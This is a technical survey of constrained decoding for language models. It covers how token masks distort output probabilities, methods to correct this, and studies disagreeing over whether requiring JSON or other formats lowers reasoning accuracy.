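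Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, predicts Φ from information the masking software already has. They let a model write 1,000 texts without a mask and recorded the parser's state at every token, along with whether the finished text was valid. They then trained a small classifier on this data to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser's state and the candidate token. The decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate.

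The comparison used Mistral 7B and 14 small grammars for operations on bits. It measured KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The average was about 0.16 for masking, 0.35 for ASAp and 0.04 for the simpler version of SHIM. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per text, masking 3.0 and ASAp 16.6. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage because it improves as it generates more texts, and it was limited to 100 per grammar. SHIM did less well on database queries, where its divergence was lower than masking's on three queries and higher on the fourth.

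In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) start from a text the model wrote without constraints. They build a simple distribution over similar texts, sample valid ones from it, and reweight these by the language model's probabilities. They report perfect accuracy on Sudoku puzzles, but this doesn't measure distortion, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution and any method that enforces the rules will find it.

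### When the conditional distribution is itself the problem

Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. With a mask blocking any token that would break the format, the model answered 27 instead of the correct 14. They attribute the error to the opening characters of the JSON, which had very low probability because the model was more likely to start with an ordinary sentence.

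Their own formula supports a different explanation. Every valid reply has to start with the same characters, so the low values of α at those steps divide the probabilities of all valid replies by the same amount. The masked distribution must then be close to the conditional distribution, and a perfectly faithful decoder would often write 27 too. The main problem is that a model doesn't reliably produce the right answer when it has to reply without working through the problem first.

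Their remedy, which fits this reading, is to have the model write an unconstrained draft first and then write the JSON under a mask with the draft in its context. Averaged over six models and four sets of reasoning problems, the share of correct and valid answers rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, it rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. The draft makes the required format more probable, but it also lets the model reason before answering, so these gains don't measure how much masking distorts what the model writes.

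*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead. The model writes several valid outputs for each input, and reinforcement learning favours those to which a frozen copy of the model assigns high probability and from which that copy could reconstruct the input. The training doesn't require correct answers. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama, scores under greedy masked decoding rose by 9.8 points on average. The trained model is as fast as before, but each new grammar requires new training. Training also doesn't always beat beam search. On finding names in text, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.787 after training, while the untrained model scored 0.857 with beam search.

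### When does the distortion matter?

The compliance rate sets a limit on the damage. A mask divides by numbers no greater than 1, so it never makes a valid text less likely than it was in the model's free output. The conditional distribution raises every valid text by the factor 1/Z. It follows that, for any group of valid texts, the probability under a mask and the probability under the conditional distribution can differ by at most:

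1 − Z

Forcing a rule causes negligible distortion when a strong model writes in a familiar format. If a model already produces valid JSON 99% of the time when sampling freely, a correct mask shifts the probability of any answer by at most one percentage point. With greedy decoding, a correct mask changes nothing when the model's own output is valid, because it removes only tokens the decoder wouldn't have picked.

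The distortion can be large when the model often breaks the rule, as happens with exact lengths, outdated function names or small models. Nie and colleagues measured it for Qwen3-8B on tiny JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts each. The largest difference in probability for any group of texts ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, depending on the format. (In the five-bit example it is 0.44.) The limit above implies that Qwen complied less than a third of the time on the format with the 0.68 difference.

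A list of allowed values in a JSON schema can have the same effect as the PyTorch names. If a model would usually answer "return" but the schema allows only "refund" and "return label", a mask lets it write "return" and then forces it to add "label", even if "refund" was more likely than "return label". Choosing values that match what the model would usually write avoids this.

Distortion can be small even when compliance is low. On Özgü and colleagues' 14 grammars, the KL divergence for masking ranged from 0.006, which is almost zero, to 0.52, slightly above the 0.47 in the five-bit example. These figures count only valid texts that the model also wrote without a mask, so they may miss strange texts that it writes only with one.

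Whether to correct the distortion also depends on the purpose. Someone who samples many outputs to generate test data or estimate a model's uncertainty needs them in the right proportions, even if each output looks fine. Greater faithfulness may not help someone who wants one good answer. Nie and colleagues measured a gap of 0.996 for strings of nested brackets that Qwen3-8B would write correctly about once in ten million attempts. A faithful decoder would reproduce the model's relative probabilities for those rare successes, and there is little reason to think that these probabilities favor the better ones.

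## Does asking for a format make answers worse?

The *format tax* is the fall in answer quality when a model has to answer in a given format:

format tax = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the format

Requiring a format could make answers worse in two ways. Asking for JSON may change how the model works through a problem, and a mask that enforces JSON may change the answer further by distorting the model's probabilities. Researchers disagree about which does more harm, and some find no harm at all.

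### The first measurements

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks: GSM8K, Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (working out where things end up after a series of swaps). Accuracy generally fell as the format restrictions became stricter, and JSON mode usually did worst. On classification tasks, such as picking one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

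Some of the largest losses had simple causes. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked only for JSON, but 23.4% when it also specified a schema. Parsing errors could account for nearly all of that 64-point drop, because Tam and colleagues report a parsing error rate of 60% for Haiku on GSM8K in JSON. They argue, however, that parsing errors don't explain the losses in general.

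Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts weren't equivalent. (Kurt works at dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software.) One JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" but didn't identify the tool, mention JSON or give a schema. When Kurt reran the tasks with better prompts, enforcing the structure raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects.

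However, Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter asked for JSON in both conditions. Kurt had therefore measured the effect of enforcing JSON but not the effect of asking for it. Castillo wrote separate free-text prompts and confirmed that Llama 3 8B did about as well or better with enforced JSON.

GPT-4o-mini, however, did worse with an enforced schema on Shuffled Objects, scoring 89.8% compared with 95.1% in free text. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened, with scores of 65.9% and 92.7%. Its scores on GSM8K and Last Letter were similar either way. Poor prompts had exaggerated the harm from requiring a format, but fixing them didn't remove it everywhere.

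### Separating the request from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, compared free-text answers with answers to a prompt that asks for a format, with and without a mask. They tested six open models and four closed ones on JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic).

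Asking for a format lowered the six open models' accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it without a mask.

Correct answers counted even if they were outside the requested format. Masks raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free text.

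Lee and colleagues think formats cut the model's reasoning short. They found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text ones, and that correct answers were most likely to turn wrong where the length changed most. This explanation is plausible, but many of the answers probably changed at random. About 24% of the correct free-text answers, or about 15% of all answers, turned wrong when the prompt asked for a format. Accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points overall, so roughly 11% of all answers must have gone from wrong to right.

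Asking for a format also made writing worse. Asking for LaTeX lowered a judge model's rating of Qwen3-32B's texts from 56.7% to 49.9%, and stripping out the markup before judging didn't help.

Most of the newer closed models didn't lose accuracy on the reasoning tasks when asked for a format. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but fell by 5.2 for the older GPT-5 nano. Many of the gains came from ZebraLogic, where a fixed template seems to help models work through the clues. Enforcing JSON didn't hurt the three newer models on average either. However, enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

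### A study with the opposite result

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on 200 GSM8K problems with reasoning mode off and concluded that the drop in accuracy comes from the token mask used in constrained decoding.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 83.9% | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| JSON requested | 80.5% | 95.1% | 79.5% |
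| JSON enforced | 55.2% | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| Cost of request | 3.4 | −4.2 | −5.7 |
| Cost of mask | 25.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |

A negative cost is a gain. Verma considers the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b noisy, so the conclusion rests mainly on Llama.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off, so the choice of models can't fully explain their disagreement. When Lee and colleagues tested it on MATH-500, asking for JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points and the mask lowered it by another 6.5. The serving software isn't an obvious explanation either, since both studies ran their open models on vLLM, although the versions and masking engines may have differed.

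Task difficulty probably matters. MATH-500 problems are harder than GSM8K problems and need more working, so a format that shortens the working can lower accuracy more.

Averaging also makes the studies look further apart than they are. The 1.6-point loss from masks in *The Format Tax* is an average over four formats and three tasks. For JSON on MATH-500 alone, the same results show an average loss of 6.6 points from the request and 4.3 from the mask. The loss from the mask there ranged from almost nothing for two models to 10.9 points for SmolLM3-3B, so it varied a lot between models in both studies.

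Scoring could explain why asking for JSON appeared to *help* two of Verma's models. In another experiment, Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K with three programs for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. If a program finds the answer more easily in JSON than in free text, asking for JSON will seem to improve the model's mathematics. Lee and colleagues' first program instead made formatting look more harmful, because it missed correct answers in formatted outputs. Replacing it with a judge model reduced the measured loss of accuracy on MATH-500 from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

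The most important difference may be whether the format left room for reasoning. The formats in *The Format Tax* have a reasoning field before the answer, but Verma doesn't print the schema or the prompts. If Llama normally wrote its reasoning before the JSON object, a mask that required JSON from the first character would have prevented that.

Verma's test of tool calls fits this explanation. A tool call is a short JSON object that specifies what a program should do, and it usually needs little written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B produced valid calls every time without a mask, and adding one left the share of correct calls at 55.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the mask raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

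### Bigger schemas and weaker models

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, varied the size of the schema. Four models attempted 100 hard competition problems in free text and with four JSON schemas. Fan requested the schemas in the prompt, without a mask. The largest schema had fields for a description of the problem, the known values, the approach, and every step with a check.

| Model | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | List of steps | Large schema |
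|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A schema with a single reasoning field made answers little or no worse. GPT-4o did very badly with the answer-only schema, which gave it no place to reason, and three of the four models did much worse with the large schema.

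The large schema also makes the prompt longer. To check whether this caused the losses, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 88.7% with a simple free-text prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the JSON, not the extra instructions.

For Haiku, though, the main cause was the limit on output length. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON answers reached the limit before finishing. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, 4.7 points below free text. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped.

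Fan argues that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's capacity, so a format hurts only models with little to spare. GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation well. The comparison between Haiku and Sonnet supports it less, because the two were about equally accurate in free text and most of Haiku's loss came from unfinished answers.

Sonnet's apparent immunity is also in doubt. When Fan later repeated the large-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan blames a change in the provider's service, but Sonnet's results stayed stable with free text and the smaller schemas, so the large schema itself seems at least as likely a cause.

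The strongest model in any of these studies is Claude Opus 4.7, which Fan tested on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON, and reasoning mode brought the JSON score back to 94.7%. On GPQA Diamond, its score was 4.0 points lower in JSON than in free text. Neither drop is statistically significant on its own. None of these studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026.

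### Can a mask make a correct answer less likely?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that it can't, as long as the prompt and the accepted format stay the same.

This follows from Reddy and colleagues' formula, in which a mask divides a valid text's probability by the α values, the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. No α is greater than 1, so the division can't make the probability smaller. If the prompt x and the model's reasoning R stay fixed, and y is the correct answer in a valid format, then:

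P_mask(y | x, R) ≥ P(y | x, R)

Suppose the correct reply is `{"answer": 14}`. The model starts with `{` 70% of the time and with prose otherwise. When it starts with `{`, it completes the reply correctly 80% of the time. Without a mask, the model gives the correct reply 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time. A mask that rules out the prose opening raises this to 80%.

The inequality is correct, but wrong answers in a valid format also become more likely, and their probability may rise much more than that of the correct answer. In the PyTorch example, the mask barely raised the probability of the correct function name but made a wrong one the most likely.

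The proof keeps the reasoning fixed, but a mask on the whole reply can change the reasoning. The result also holds without this restriction if the required format includes the reasoning, because we can then treat the reasoning and the answer as a single text. The mask makes every valid text with a correct answer at least as likely as before, so the total probability of these texts can't fall.

The argument does need strict scoring, which counts a correct answer outside the format as wrong. Imagine a model that follows a request for JSON half the time. Its JSON answers are right 60% of the time. When it ignores the request, it writes out its working in prose and is right 90% of the time. Suppose that under a mask, all its answers are like its current JSON answers.

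| Which answers count | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Only valid JSON | 30% | 60% |
| Any correct answer | 75% | 60% |

The same mask doubles accuracy under one rule and lowers it by 15 points under the other. This explains how Nguyen and colleagues could find that masks help while Lee and colleagues found a small loss.

Strict scoring produces some very large gains from masking. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% with a mask, because a JSON parser could read only 0.2% of its unmasked replies. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct JSON object as a failure if the model wraps it in code-block markup. This matters to anyone whose software can't read the reply, but it isn't a mathematical error, and a short program could remove the markup. The mask did little when a model already followed the format. Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% on Last Letter with and without it.

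A mask can also improve answers when the developer knows their required format. Answers on Last Letter always have four letters, and requiring exactly four raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0% when the model reasoned in free text first. Part of the gain came from removing spaces between letters, but the mask also made the model restore letters it had dropped.

### How much can a mask cost?

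The inequality also limits how far accuracy can fall under lenient scoring. A correct mask never makes a valid text less likely, so it can only take probability away from replies that break the format. If the prompt stays the same, accuracy can therefore fall by at most the share of replies that would have broken the format without the mask.

If the prompt was the same and the mask worked properly, the 25.3-point loss Verma reports for Llama 3.1 8B means that at least a quarter of the model's unmasked replies didn't fit the enforced grammar. Verma suggests doing without a mask when a model already produces valid JSON reliably, but a correct mask hardly lowers the score of such a model.

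Asking for JSON can still lower accuracy, because the inequality only compares two ways of decoding the same prompt. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which used a mask in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in free text before writing JSON. Yet Kurt got 77% from Llama 3 8B on the same task with all the reasoning inside JSON, after adding a worked example to the prompt. That 75-point difference between two JSON prompts is far larger than most of the effects these studies attribute to masks.

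### Reasoning first, formatting second

Someone who needs both correct reasoning and valid output should usually let the model reason in free text and enforce the format only on the final answer.

Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second pass. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and significantly lowered it in 2. Reasoning mode improved accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11. On writing tasks, the second pass recovered nearly all of what Qwen3-32B lost by answering directly in the format, while reasoning mode didn't help.

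Answering in free text and then formatting the answer in a second pass sometimes scores higher than free text alone, by about 7 points for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond. Separating reasoning from formatting can't explain this gain, because the first pass is already a free-text answer. The second pass must have corrected some answers or made them easier for the scoring program to find.

A model can also reason and format its answer in a single reply. Fan told models to think first and then write the JSON, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unconstrained until it produces a trigger token, then switches on the mask. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens, while a second pass nearly doubled the token count.

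Converting a draft answer into the requested format can introduce new mistakes. When Qwen3-8B converted its ZebraLogic answers into LaTeX given a grammar but no examples, its accuracy was 36 points lower than with free text. With examples in the prompt, its accuracy was slightly higher than with free text. It is therefore worth including an example and checking that the final answer matches the draft.

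If everything has to go into one JSON object, the reasoning field should come before the answer, and the schema should leave out fields that nobody will use. The token limit should cover both the reasoning and the JSON. Forcing a tool call is especially risky for hard problems because the model may skip its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Fan's problems fell from 60% to 10% when it had to reply with a tool call.

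For classification and other tasks that need little reasoning, enforcing the format directly is usually fine. For harder tasks, developers can test free text, requested JSON and enforced JSON on their own problems. They can check whether a low score comes from bad reasoning or bad formatting by scoring each set of replies twice, first counting correct answers only when the format is valid, then counting all correct answers regardless of format.
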